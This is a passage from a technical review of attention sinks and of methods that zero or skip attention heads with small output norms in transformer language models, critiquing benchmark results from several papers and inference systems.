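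Sinks are also too common to identify inactive heads on their own. Gu and colleagues counted a head as having a sink if the first token received more than 0.3 of its attention on average in texts of 64 tokens. A head just above that threshold still gives nearly 70% of its attention to other tokens. By this standard, 99.0% of heads in Llama-3-8B, 97.5% in Mistral-7B and 77.0% in GPT-2 XL had a sink. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues could zero only about 12% of heads on average in the models they tested.

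A head can also have a small output without a visible sink. In Meta's OPT models, some heads that spread their attention evenly have small outputs. Another case follows from a test in which Gu and colleagues repeated a single token throughout the input. The share of heads with a sink fell from 99.0% to zero in Llama-3-8B. They prove that every position then has the same stream vector, extreme values included, so no position stands out. The value vectors must also be identical, so averaging them gives the same vector whatever the attention weights. Every head would therefore output the first token's value vector at every position, and that vector is short in most layers. The output norm would show that these outputs are small, but the first-token attention score would not.

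Training affects how many heads develop sinks. Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each, changing one setting at a time. They counted these heads much as Gu and colleagues had, but included sinks at any position in the first half of the text.

| Change to the model or its training | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.0% | 3,818 |
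| Twice as many training tokens | 63.3% | 1,848 |
| No weight decay | 33.8% | 12,275 |
| Input-dependent gate on each head | 6.4% | 186 |
| Extra normalisation of each block's output | 44.7% | 520 |
| No loss on the first 1,024 positions | 13.0% | 38,470 |

The gate result agrees with Qiu and colleagues' finding. The extra normalisation removed most of the extreme values but hardly any sinks, so a sink doesn't require a long stream vector at the first token. The last row suggests what sinks are for. Sun and colleagues observed that heads with sinks otherwise attend mostly to nearby tokens, and they argue that a sink lets such a head ignore distant text when the nearby text is enough. If so, a head with a strong sink and a short output may still pass on useful information from the last few words.

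### Zeroing the first token's value vector

If the first token's value vector carries nothing useful, replacing it with zeros should not change the model's performance. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* tested this on Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B with nine benchmarks, zeroing the vector either in every head or only in heads that gave the first token more than 0.75 of their attention on average. The table shows the average score and the scores on three of the benchmarks, including HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage.

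| Model | Heads changed | Average | MMLU | HellaSwag | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 70.36 | 75.42 | 74.97 | 87.64 |
| | All | 64.10 | 50.27 | 61.02 | 87.57 |
| | Sink weight above 0.75 | 70.38 | 75.46 | 76.32 | 87.87 |
| Qwen3-14B | None | 66.91 | 79.05 | 78.84 | 82.41 |
| | All | 65.90 | 74.67 | 75.76 | 81.73 |
| | Sink weight above 0.75 | 67.09 | 79.05 | 79.78 | 81.80 |

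Zeroing the vector in every head lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 25 points on MMLU and 14 on HellaSwag. The larger model lost more than 4 points on MMLU, although the paper calls the drop from zeroing every head "negligible". Only selective zeroing left both models' averages intact.

Part of the damage may come from the early layers. Sun and colleagues found that the extreme values in Qwen3-8B first appear in the MLP of layer 7. Up to that point, the attention blocks receive a fairly ordinary first token. Its value vectors may carry real information, which zeroing every head also deletes. However, the extreme values also first appear in layer 7 of Qwen3-14B, which lost much less, so this can't be the whole explanation. It is also unclear why GSM8K scores barely moved while MMLU scores collapsed.

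The selective result supports a narrower claim, that the first token's value vector is dispensable in heads that attend very heavily to that token. It doesn't show that the heads themselves are dispensable, because a head with a sink weight of 0.8 still uses the other 0.2 to average the remaining tokens, and the experiment didn't change that part of its output. Blocking attention to the first token would change it, since the softmax would redistribute the 0.8 among the other tokens and make that part of the output five times as long.

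Tokens other than the first can also be sinks. The same paper notes that punctuation can draw heavy attention while carrying information gathered from the preceding words. It recommends looking for tokens with both a high attention weight and a short value vector.

### Output length in a growing stream

Csordás and colleagues compared block outputs with the residual stream in Llama-3.1-70B on ten GSM8K problems and found that the outputs grew more slowly with depth than the stream. The ratio of output norm to stream norm was fairly steady through the first half of the model, dropped sharply near the middle, especially for attention blocks, and rose again in the last few layers. These figures are for whole blocks, so individual heads in the second half may still make large contributions.

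A single absolute threshold is misleading because the stream grows. The table compares two made-up heads, using the bound on how much a head's contribution can change the stream's direction.

| | Head in an early layer | Head in a late layer |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the stream | 10 | 200 |
| Length of the contribution | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| Contribution divided by stream | 4% | 0.75% |
| Largest possible turn | 2.3° | 0.4° |

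A threshold of 1 would zero the early head and keep the late one, although the early head can change the stream's direction about five times as much. If head outputs get longer with depth, an absolute threshold tends to zero heads in early layers, where the stream is shortest.

The relative head output norm divides by the layer's mean, which corrects for this growth but hides the drop that Csordás and colleagues found. Dividing each contribution by the norm of the residual stream would keep the drop visible.

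That division should happen at each position before any averaging, because stream lengths can vary widely within a text. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that in GPT-2 models the length of the first token's stream vector grows from about 500 to 3,600 in layer 3. In versions of the models without normalisation, that length stays between about 300 and 500 in all layers. A contribution of length 50 is 10% of a stream of length 500 but 1.4% of one of length 3,600. In a ten-token text with one position at 3,600 and nine at 500, the average stream length would be 810, and dividing by that would make the contribution look like 6% at every position.

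### What a measured length leaves open

A contribution can be small relative to the residual stream and still matter to the prediction. When Csordás and colleagues skipped single layers in the second half of Llama-3.1-70B, later layers' outputs changed little, but the final predictions changed about as much as when they skipped earlier layers. Skipping a second-half layer only at earlier positions barely changed predictions at later positions, except for some layers at the very top. The norm at the last position may therefore be a better guide than the average over the prompt, especially for late heads.

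Output norm also doesn't show whether a head strengthens or weakens a feature. In much of the first half of the same model, block outputs pointed partly against the residual stream, which suggests that they were erasing information. After the middle, they pointed partly along it. One head could strengthen a feature while another with the same norm weakens it, and removing one would push the prediction in the opposite direction from removing the other.

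A head that is dormant on Wikipedia can be active on code, so a norm measured on one kind of text may not hold for another. Even on the same text, head outputs are recorded with all the model's heads in place, so they don't show the effect of removing one. Later blocks may compensate for the missing head or magnify the error.

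## Benchmark experiments that zero many small-output heads at once

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested zeroing many heads at once in 14 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters: four from Meta's Llama 3 family, four from the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2, and six from Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Eight are base models, trained mainly to predict text, and six are fine-tuned versions of them.

### Twelve ways to score a head

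The experiment compared six scores, each based on a different idea of what makes a head inactive, because output norm might not be the right measure.

| Score | What it measures | A head looks inactive when the score is |
|---|---|---|
| First-token attention score | Average attention weight on the first token | High |
| Attention entropy | How widely each position spreads its attention, averaged over positions | Low |
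| First-token value norm | Length of the first token's value vector | Low |
| Average value norm | Average length of all the value vectors | Low |
| Last-token output norm | Length of the head output at the last position | Low |
| Average output norm | Average length of the head output over all positions | Low |

Very high entropy could also suggest inactivity, since a head that attends equally to every token isn't selecting anything. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues left that case out because heads in early layers often behave this way and early layers tend to be important.

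Each score also has a relative version, which divides a head's score by the mean for its layer, making twelve scores in all. Raw values are hard to compare between layers. In Llama-3.2-3B, for example, a value norm of 1.0 may be the largest in the first layer and the smallest in the last.

The scores select different heads. When thresholds were set to flag about 10% of heads in Llama-3.1-8B on 100 web texts, the two scores that agreed most were average output norm and last-token output norm. Their overlap was 0.58 (the number of heads both flag, divided by the number at least one flags). If each flags the same number of heads, they share about 73% of them.

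### Relative output norm, step by step

In symbols, relative head output norm, the most successful of the twelve scores, is

$$r_h = \frac{\bar n_h}{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{k=1}^{H}\bar n_k}, \qquad \bar n_h = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|z_i^{(h)}\|$$

where $N$ is the number of positions in the input and $H$ the number of heads in the layer. The code zeroes the head if $r_h$ is below a threshold $\tau$. The table applies a threshold of 0.4 to a made-up layer of four heads.

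| Input | Average output norms | Layer mean | Relative norms | Heads zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First question | 0.3, 0.9, 1.2, 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.3, 0.9, 1.2, 1.6 | Head 1 |
| Second question | 1.0, 1.8, 0.6, 4.6 | 2.0 | 0.5, 0.9, 0.3, 2.3 | Head 3 |
| Third question | 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 9.0 | 3.0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33, 3.0 | Heads 1, 2 and 3 |

The rule zeroes head 3 on the second question although its output has twice the norm of head 1's output on the first. On the third question, the rule zeroes three heads because the fourth has an unusually large output norm, which raises the layer mean. With a threshold below 1, the rule can never zero a whole layer, because at least one head is always at or above the mean, but an absolute threshold can.

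### Setting thresholds and zeroing heads

To choose thresholds, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues collected head scores on MMLU prompts and took every fifth percentile from the 0th to the 30th. For first-token attention they counted percentiles from the top, because the heads to zero are those with high scores. This gave seven thresholds per score for each model, ranging from one that zeroed almost no heads to one meant to zero 30% of them.

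A threshold at the 10th percentile flags 10% of head scores over the whole dataset. The experiment selects heads separately for each input, so one question might lose 4% of the model's heads and another 16%. The reported share is the average over all questions. As a baseline, the experiment also zeroed heads chosen uniformly at random.

Zeroing heads in early layers changes the inputs to later ones, so thresholds measured on an intact model might flag a different number of heads once zeroing begins. The first version of the paper, from April 2025, reports a check for this, in which the percentage of flagged heads in each layer stayed stable. Which heads were flagged could still have changed, because the check covers only their number.

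### Results on MMLU

The table gives the largest share of heads that Sandoval-Segura and colleagues could zero while keeping MMLU accuracy within 1% of baseline. The third column gives the result from the best of the other eleven scores for each model.

| Model | First-token attention | Best of the other scores | Best score overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8.34% | 8.05% | First-token attention |
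| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 6.87% | 13.04% | Relative output norm |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.56% | 17.11% | Relative output norm |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.01% | 10.97% | Relative output norm |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.42% | 8.34% | Relative output norm |
| OLMo-2-7B-SFT | 1.70% | 18.95% | Relative output norm |
| OLMo-2-7B-DPO | 2.14% | 20.60% | Relative output norm |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 1.46% | 19.54% | Relative output norm |
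| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 7.43% | 14.42% | Relative last-token output norm |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7.55% | 7.49% | First-token attention |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5.67% | 8.78% | Average output norm |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.25% | 7.54% | Relative output norm |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.13% | 5.76% | Relative average value norm |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 11.04% | 9.88% | First-token attention |
| **Average** | **4.61%** | **12.18%** | |

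In Llama-3.1-8B, 17.11% is about 175 of 1,024 heads on a typical question. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 5.76% is about 45 of 784. First-token attention did better in three models, by at most 1.2 percentage points (in Qwen2.5-14B).

The paper also ranks the scores by the area under their accuracy curves, which covers every threshold tested, not only the point where accuracy has dropped by 1%. Relative output norm came first in 8 of the 14 models and in the top three in 13. The plain average norm came first in another 2.

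Relative output norm was the best score in the table for all four OLMo 2 models and three of the four Llama models, but for only one of the six Qwen2.5 models.

### What the 12% average measures

The average of 12.18% uses the best of eleven scores for each model, so using relative output norm alone would give a lower figure. On Qwen2.5-3B, for instance, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues report 7.29% for relative output norm and 8.78% for the plain average norm.

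The published figures put the average yield of relative output norm alone between 8.8% and 12.1% over the 14 models. The table gives its yield in the eight models where it was the best score, and the 7.29% is its yield in a ninth. In the other five, its yield can't exceed the figure in the third column. The upper bound assumes it matched that figure in all five, and the lower bound assumes it yielded nothing in them. Even 8.8% is well above the 4.61% for first-token attention, so the advantage of output norm doesn't depend on comparing one score with the best of eleven.

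The average also depends on the mix of models. The three fine-tuned OLMo 2 models share a base model, and without them the average falls to 10.1%. The Llama models are related too, because Meta made Llama-3.2-3B by pruning Llama-3.1-8B and then training the result to imitate a larger model. The 14 results are therefore much weaker evidence about transformers in general than results from 14 independently trained models would be.

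Sandoval-Segura and colleagues set the thresholds on inputs from MMLU, the same benchmark they used to measure accuracy. This isn't a serious leak, because setting a threshold uses only the heads' scores and not the correct answers. Picking the best-performing head score for each model is more of a concern because it does use the answers, so a score that did well on these questions by chance would look better than it is. Choosing the score and threshold on half the questions and measuring accuracy on the other half would give a fairer estimate.

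A cutoff at 1% can also exaggerate small differences. Suppose one model loses 0.9 points of accuracy when 5% of its heads are zeroed and 0.95 points when 10% are. The share of heads that can be zeroed is then at least 10%. If another model loses 1.1 points at 5%, and its accuracy falls linearly up to there, its share is only 4.5%. A difference of 0.2 points in accuracy has more than halved the share. This may partly explain why the share for first-token attention is 8.56% in Llama-3.1-8B but 1.01% in its fine-tuned version, although the paper finds that fine-tuning hardly changes the distribution of that score.

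### How small the zeroed outputs are

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues needed a threshold of 0.457 to flag 15% of heads in OLMo-2-7B-Instruct as inactive on MMLU. The threshold is relative to the layer's average, so a head could count as inactive even if its outputs were nearly half as long as that average. Some of the flagged heads' outputs are far from zero.

In a layer where 15% of heads score below the 0.457 threshold, those heads account for less than 7% of the layer's total output length (0.15 × 0.457 = 0.069). A random 15% of heads would account for 15% on average, so part of any advantage over zeroing random heads comes from removing less output.

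The share is smaller still if the contributions are at right angles, because the squares of their lengths add. If the output projection also scaled every head's output by the same factor, the flagged heads would account for at most about 3% of the squared length of the attention block's output (0.15 × 0.457² = 0.031). Removing them would turn that output by about 10 degrees at most. Real contributions can align or cancel, so this calculation shows only that a fairly generous threshold is compatible with a modest change in the output. Direction matters especially in OLMo 2 because the model normalises the attention block's output.

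Across three models, the average share of heads that could be zeroed within 1% was 8.60% with the norm taken before the output projection and 8.29% with the norm taken after it. In these models, errors in ranking heads by norm therefore don't seem to come from assuming that a head with a small output makes a small contribution. But similar shares don't prove that the same heads were zeroed in both cases.

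The first version also replaced the outputs of flagged heads with random noise of the same mean and standard deviation. In Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU accuracy stayed within 0.5% of the original even with more than 11% of heads (apparently of all heads in the model) producing noise. Zeroing worked for a larger share, as the geometry would suggest. If the outputs average about zero, independent noise of the same length is about 1.4 times as far from the original output as zero is. The noise result suggests that the exact direction of many of these small outputs matters little for MMLU.

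### Whether the same heads are inactive each time

If the same heads were inactive on every question, engineers could delete them. The first version counted how often each head fell below a relative-norm threshold of 0.478 across the MMLU questions. Few heads did so on every question. In Qwen2.5-14B, 12 of 1,920 heads did.

Most heads almost never fell below the threshold. The table shows the percentage of heads in each model that did so on no more than 3% of questions.

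| Model | Heads flagged on 0–3% of questions |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 63.9% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 64.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 73.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 76.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.9% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, these figures allow a rough estimate of how much the selection changes between questions. The threshold flags about 14% of heads, or 143, on an average question. Some 750 heads are almost never flagged, and they can account for at most 23 of the 143. The other 274 or so, about a quarter of all heads, must account for the rest, so on average each of them is flagged on 44–52% of questions. An average head in this group is therefore above the threshold about half the time, and deleting all 274 would remove many heads on questions where their outputs are not small.

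The share of flagged heads also varied with the type of text. Across 10,000 web texts, it correlated best with a measure that combined the proportion of alphabetic characters with a classifier's estimate of the probability that the text was English.

Fesser and colleagues cite this work for the claim that a head can do something useful for some queries and suppress its output for others. The benchmark result shows such variation only between inputs, not between positions within one input, because the code zeroes a head at all positions or at none.

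### Why first-token attention finds fewer heads

First-token attention is a poor way to choose which heads to zero in OLMo 2, because few of its heads attend heavily to the first token on MMLU. To flag 15% of heads in OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues had to lower the threshold to 0.077. At that threshold, a flagged head may give over 90% of its attention to other tokens, so zeroing these heads removes ones that function normally.

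The required threshold also changes between benchmarks, far more than the threshold for relative output norm does. The table gives the thresholds that flag 15% of heads in the same model. PIQA tests physical common sense, and WinoGrande tests whether a model can tell which of two candidates a pronoun refers to.

| Benchmark | First-token attention | Relative output norm |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.077 | 0.457 |
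| PIQA | 0.265 | 0.435 |
| WinoGrande | 0.109 | 0.473 |

For first-token attention, the highest threshold is 3.4 times the lowest, compared with only 1.09 times for relative output norm. On MMLU, first-token attention flagged heads mostly in later layers, including over 60% of those in layer 23, while on PIQA it flagged over half the heads in layer 3. The layers in which relative output norm flagged heads stayed much the same.

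Some of that stability is built in, since dividing by the layer mean removes any change that affects a whole layer. Even if a threshold transfers well, the heads it flags may not be safe to remove. Thresholds also transfer less well between models. In the first version, a fixed first-token threshold flagged 4.2% of heads in OLMo-2-7B and 11.2% in Llama-3.2-3B on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. A fixed output-norm threshold flagged 1.3% and 3.2%, respectively. The paper calls output norm more stable, but the percentages differ between the models by a factor of about 2.5 for output norm and 2.7 for first-token attention.

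In models with strong sinks, high first-token attention is still a reasonable sign that a head is dispensable. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) zeroed heads one at a time in Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B, and zeroing those with the highest first-token attention consistently had little effect on MMLU. This agrees with the finding that 8.56% of heads could be removed from Llama-3.1-8B when selected by first-token attention. But removing heads one at a time can't show whether their small effects add up, which is the reason for zeroing many together.

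The two versions of Sandoval-Segura and colleagues' paper differ on how much the scores agree. In the first, first-token attention and output norm each flagged about 14% of heads in Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, and 68% of the heads flagged by first-token attention were also flagged by output norm. Random selection would give about 15%. In the published version, with about 10% of heads flagged on web text, every score except relative first-token attention had less than 19% agreement with first-token attention. The texts and thresholds differ, but the drop is large, so both measurements are worth running on the same inputs.

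The first version of the paper tested a rule that combined the first-token score with a requirement that the first token's value vector be short. It listed this rule among those that performed poorly or failed to generalise across models. Another rejected rule added up the lengths of the value vectors, weighted by the average attention each token received. Its results were mixed, which the paper attributes to differences in the scale of norms between models. This rule also ignores direction, so it misses any head whose value vectors cancel.

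The first version also set the first token's value vector to zero in five consecutive layers at a time and measured average accuracy on four benchmarks. Accuracy fell most when those layers were near the start of the model, which supports the idea that the first token carries useful information there. In later layers, the change did not lower accuracy in most models, but it did in OLMo-2-7B. A head in OLMo 2 that attends to the first token may therefore be retrieving information the model uses.

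### Two smaller benchmarks and their sampling error

The published paper repeats the test on PIQA and WinoGrande. On average, 21.38% of heads could be zeroed on PIQA and 14.45% on WinoGrande without lowering the score by more than 1%, compared with 12.18% on MMLU. To conclude that these tasks need fewer heads, one would also need to know how precisely each benchmark can measure a 1% drop.

If a model answers a fraction $p$ of $n$ questions correctly, the standard error of its accuracy is

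$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

This is the typical difference between the measured accuracy and the accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar questions. It overstates the uncertainty here, however, because the intact model and the zeroed model answer the same questions. Only questions that change between right and wrong affect the difference. If a fraction $q$ of questions change and accuracy drops by $d$, the standard error of the drop is

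$$\sqrt{\frac{q-d^2}{n}}$$

The table assumes plausible baseline accuracies of 65%, 80% and 75%, a one-point drop, and a change on 5% of questions. It uses the standard validation sets for PIQA and WinoGrande.

| Benchmark | Questions | Standard error of one accuracy | Standard error of the drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.40 points | 0.19 points |
| PIQA | 1,838 | 0.93 points | 0.52 points |
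| WinoGrande | 1,267 | 1.22 points | 0.63 points |

On MMLU, a one-point drop is 2.5 times the standard error of a single accuracy and about five times the standard error of the paired comparison, so sampling error is unlikely to hide a loss much larger than one point. On the other two benchmarks, one point is about one standard error of a single accuracy and less than twice the standard error of the paired comparison, so a true loss of two points could quite easily appear as a loss of one.

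The paired errors depend on how many answers change, and would be about 1.4 times as large if zeroing changed 10% of answers. If "within 1%" means 1% of the baseline rather than one percentage point, the permitted drop from 65% accuracy is only 0.65 points, which is still more than three times the paired error on MMLU.

Noise also tends to raise the reported shares. Picking the best of many scores favours those raised by chance, and chance has a larger effect on a small benchmark. This may explain some of the 9-percentage-point gap between PIQA and MMLU in the share of heads, but the gap could also reflect PIQA's simpler questions or its shorter prompts, which had no solved examples.

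### Fine-tuning changes the shares more than the scores

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues compared the distribution of head scores in different models using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the values in one distribution would have to move to match another. For every score, each fine-tuned model was closest to its own base model. They conclude that fine-tuning hardly changes how heads behave. Among the Qwen2.5 base models, size also made little difference until 14 billion parameters, when most of the distributions changed.

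Fine-tuning changed the share of heads that could be zeroed a lot, but in no consistent direction. In OLMo-2-7B, the share rose from 8.34% in the base model to 18.95% after the first stage of fine-tuning. In Llama-3.1-8B, it fell from 17.11% to 10.97%. It also rose in Llama-3.2-3B and fell in Qwen2.5-7B.

Both findings can be true because the Wasserstein distance ignores which head has which score. If two heads exchanged scores, the distance would be zero. Even if every head kept its score, fine-tuning could change how later layers use its contribution, or change the margins between answer options. The 1% cutoff can also turn a small change in accuracy into a large change in the share of heads that can be zeroed. Two models with nearly the same distribution of output norms can therefore differ by a factor of two in how many heads can be zeroed, so a threshold that is safe for one may not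 be safe for the other.

### Tasks that require a written answer

The first version tested six models on four multiple-choice benchmarks without solved examples (MMLU, ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag and WinoGrande) and on GSM8K, where the model writes out its solutions. In that version, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues reported that they could zero 16.0% to 26.8% of heads and keep accuracy within 1% of the baseline.

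The version that Sandoval-Segura and colleagues published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026 covers more models but drops GSM8K, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag. It warns that one wrongly zeroed head could ruin a generated answer, although an earlier test had apparently succeeded. For example, it suggests that a model with too many heads zeroed might produce a token from another language.

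The GSM8K result is some evidence that zeroing small-output heads can work during generation, but it deserves less weight than the published MMLU result. The test set has 1,319 problems, so the standard error of an accuracy between 50% and 80% is 1.1 to 1.4 points, which is more than the tolerance. It would also be surprising if more heads could be zeroed when a model writes a solution, where errors can spread, than when it answers a multiple-choice question.

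Other work suggests that GSM8K is more fragile. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) zeroed five random heads in Llama-3.1-8B, about 0.5% of the total. The table shows the average change on five tasks.

| Task | Average change | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | −0.21% | 0.37 |
| HellaSwag | −0.78% | 0.53 |
| MBPP (short programs) | −1.15% | 2.28 |
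| HumanEval (code) | −2.68% | 1.79 |
| GSM8K | −5.99% | 5.82 |

The GSM8K figure comes from zeroing random heads and varies so much that its average is uncertain, so it doesn't contradict the result for small-output heads. Zeroing the five heads that the same paper identified as most important for GSM8K made accuracy fall by 40.6%. Wrongly zeroing one head in a hundred could therefore lower accuracy much more on GSM8K than on MMLU, and the share of heads that can be zeroed on multiple-choice questions shouldn't be assumed to hold for written answers without a new test.

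### The cost of finding inactive heads

Zeroing a head doesn't by itself make the model faster. The model must compute the output of every head in the layer to calculate relative output norm, including the heads it then zeroes. The only step left is the multiplication by the output projection, which the published code performs as usual, with zeros in place of the discarded outputs. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues acknowledge this and say their aim is to understand inactive heads, not to speed up inference. They also note that scores that don't require every head's output might still take as much time to compute as they save.

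They suggest that a small network called a router could learn to predict which heads an input needs, so that the model could skip computing the others. A model might also avoid storing keys and values for inactive heads. That would be risky with per-input selection, because a head that is inactive while the model reads the prompt may become active during the answer, when the earlier keys and values it needs would be missing.

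No independent group appears to have repeated the many-head experiment. A useful replication would fix one score and one threshold in advance, apply them to models that were not used to choose them, and report how many answers changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right, as well as the net change in accuracy.

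## Inference systems that compute only the largest-output heads

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues had to compute every head's output before deciding which to zero, so zeroing saved no computation. A system meant to speed up a model has to choose heads before computing their outputs. Several such systems try to pick the heads that will have the largest outputs, and their results give more evidence on whether models can do without the small ones.

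An early example is SpAtten, a chip design for running attention. Wang, Zhang and Han (2020) scored each head by summing the absolute values of all the numbers in its output, over every position and every layer so far. They assumed that heads with larger outputs should influence the result more, because the output projection combines all the heads. Unlike the Euclidean norm, this sum also depends on how the output is spread across coordinates. An output of length 1 with 64 coordinates scores 1 if only one coordinate is nonzero, and 8 if all the coordinates are equal in size.

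The chip skips a low-scoring head in every following layer. However, heads with the same number in different layers have no built-in connection. Reordering the heads in one layer, along with their slices of the output projection, leaves the model's predictions unchanged. The outputs of head 5 in layers 1 to 6 are therefore weak evidence about head 5 in layer 7. This may be one reason the saving was small. Across 30 benchmarks with BERT and GPT-2 models, Wang and colleagues could remove only about 9% of the heads (a 1.1-fold reduction) without losing accuracy. They left the first 30% of layers intact and fine-tuned the models to recover accuracy.

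### Deja Vu's two-pass test

*Deja Vu* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) relies on output norm much more heavily. When a large model generates text one token at a time, it spends most of the time reading its weights from memory, and the attention blocks account for about a third of that reading. If a system can identify in advance which heads to skip, it doesn't have to read their weights.

They first tested whether skipping was possible at all, using Meta's OPT models with 30, 66 and 175 billion parameters. They ran each input through the model twice:

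1. The first pass used the whole model and recorded which heads and MLP neurons had large output norms.
2. The second pass used only those heads and neurons.

The two passes gave similar predictions on every task tested. On average, the second pass could leave out up to 80% of the heads and 95% of the MLP neurons for a given token. OPT-175B has 96 heads per layer, so about 19 would remain. Different examples needed different heads, so permanently deleting the unused 80% would not work.

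"Similar" is a loose standard, but the test shows that norms measured in the intact model remain useful after many heads are removed, even though each removal changes the inputs to later layers.

### Why evenly spread attention tends to give a small output

Liu and colleagues noticed that heads with small outputs often spread their attention fairly evenly over the text. Their example is a sentence about a shipping company that offers vehicle options "like car and", where the model should predict "truck". Two heads in one layer attended strongly to "like" and "shipping", while a third attended roughly equally to all of the text. Dropping heads like the third did not affect the prediction.

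Heads that attend evenly tend to have short outputs because they average many value vectors. If a head attends equally to 100 value vectors of length 5 that are all at right angles to one another, its output has length 0.5, compared with 5 if it attends to just one of them. But an evenly attending head can still have a large output if the value vectors share a component. Suppose each vector is the sum of a shared part of length 3 and an individual part of length 4, with the individual parts at right angles to the shared part and to one another. Averaging mostly cancels the individual parts but keeps the shared part, so the output has length 3.03. Liu and colleagues call even attention and small output "highly correlated", but they give no coefficient in the main text.

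A head can have a small output whether its attention is concentrated or spread out. Many heads put nearly all their attention on a sink with a tiny value vector, while a head that attends evenly can have values that cancel. Attention entropy is therefore a poor substitute for the output norm. *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval* (2025) keeps the heads with the lowest entropy, meaning the most concentrated attention, and zeroes the rest while the model generates text. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues instead treated low entropy as a sign that a head was inactive. The first rule would keep a head that attends only to a sink, and the second would zero it. The output norm is small for both this head and the evenly attending one, which correctly reflects how little they add.

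### Predicting which heads will have large outputs

Deja Vu uses a small two-layer network for each layer to predict which heads will have large outputs. Each network's only input is the residual stream at the current position, although a head's output depends on all earlier tokens. To train these networks, Liu and colleagues ran the full model on 500 random samples of web text and labelled a head as active whenever its output norm reached a threshold. *Dynamic Activation Pitfalls in LLaMA Models* (2024) used the same kind of label to rebuild the predictor for LLaMA models.

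The predictor needs only the residual stream at the current position. Liu and colleagues argue that this is enough because, after the first few layers, the stream there has already absorbed information from earlier tokens. The stream also changes slowly. In OPT-175B, from the second layer on, the inputs to consecutive layers have a cosine similarity of about 0.99, an angle of about 8 degrees. The predictor can therefore use the current layer's input to choose heads for the next layer while the current layer is still running.

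Skipping a head leaves gaps in its key-value cache. If a head is inactive at token 20 but active at token 30, the cache has no key or value for token 20. Deja Vu stores the layer's input at token 20 and uses it to compute the missing key and value at token 30.

The table shows results for OPT-175B when the predictor skipped about half the heads and all the MLPs ran in full. The last two rows show perplexity, where lower is better.

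| Test | What the model has to do | All heads | Half the heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| CB | Judge whether a text supports a claim | 35.23% | 35.44% |
| COPA | Pick a cause or effect | 86% | 86% |
| LAMBADA | Predict the last word of a passage | 75.84% | 75.86% |
| OpenBookQA | Answer elementary science questions | 44.6% | 44.6% |
| PIQA | Use physical common sense | 80.96% | 80.63% |
| RTE | Judge whether one sentence implies another | 60.29% | 59.21% |
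| WinoGrande | Work out what a pronoun refers to | 72.61% | 72.45% |
| WikiText | Predict encyclopaedia text | 10.82 | 10.87 |
| C4 | Predict web text | 7.72 | 7.74 |

The largest drop was on RTE, where the model answered three fewer of the 277 questions correctly. Perplexity on WikiText rose by 0.4%. The figures for CB and C4 are identical to those for a version that made only the MLPs sparse, so one of the two sets may contain a copying error. Such an error wouldn't change the overall finding that the model lost very little performance.

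The predictor was right about 93% of the time in the middle layers and nearly 99% in the early and late ones. In a layer with 96 heads, 93% accuracy means about seven wrong decisions per token, which evidently did little harm. When BLOOM, a model from a different family, ran with only half its heads and 70% of its MLP neurons, its scores on seven tasks changed by between −1.1 and +0.6 points.

### Choosing heads without context

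Liu and colleagues also tested whether the choice of heads must depend on context. They fed every block the original token embeddings instead of the residual stream and recorded which heads and neurons had large output norms. They then ran the model normally with only those heads and neurons. Accuracy dropped even when they kept half of the model, whereas when they chose heads and neurons using the actual residual stream, average accuracy did not drop until they removed about 75% of the model.

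So a norm is a useful guide only if it is computed from an input close to the one the head will receive. The comparison is rather harsh, though, because a block in layer 60 never receives raw embeddings in normal use, and the norms it produces from them may mean very little. The result also covers heads and neurons together, so it doesn't show how much of the loss came from choosing the wrong heads.

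### Polar Sparsity and the top heads in each layer

Deja Vu works best when a model serves one request at a time. Servers usually process many requests together with the same weights. A neuron that is idle for one request is often active for another, so with enough requests the server needs nearly every neuron. But each request has its own keys and values, so skipping a head for one request avoids reading that request's keys and values for the head, even if other requests use it.

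Shrestha, Settlemyer and colleagues (2025), in *Polar Sparsity*, built a system around this difference. They first ranked the heads in each layer by output norm, kept the top ones, set the rest to zero and measured perplexity on WikiText-2. With 30% of heads active, perplexity rose by 5% in OPT-66B but by 37.4% in the smaller OPT-6.7B. The average loss per token rose by about 0.05 and 0.32, respectively. No model they tested got drastically worse until they zeroed more than half its heads.

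Shrestha and colleagues suggest that larger models tolerate skipping a larger share of their heads because they have more of them. Thirty per cent of a layer's heads is about 22 in OPT-66B and 10 in OPT-6.7B. This explanation fits the result, but the two models also differ in depth and width, so head count may not be the cause.

They kept all the heads in the first layer. In a range of models, that layer scored highest on a separate measure of how much each layer's attention matters. Ranking heads within each layer can't show this difference between layers, and neither can relative output norm. Keeping the whole first layer is also consistent with Deja Vu's measurements, in which block outputs were much smaller in norm than the residual stream in every layer except the first.

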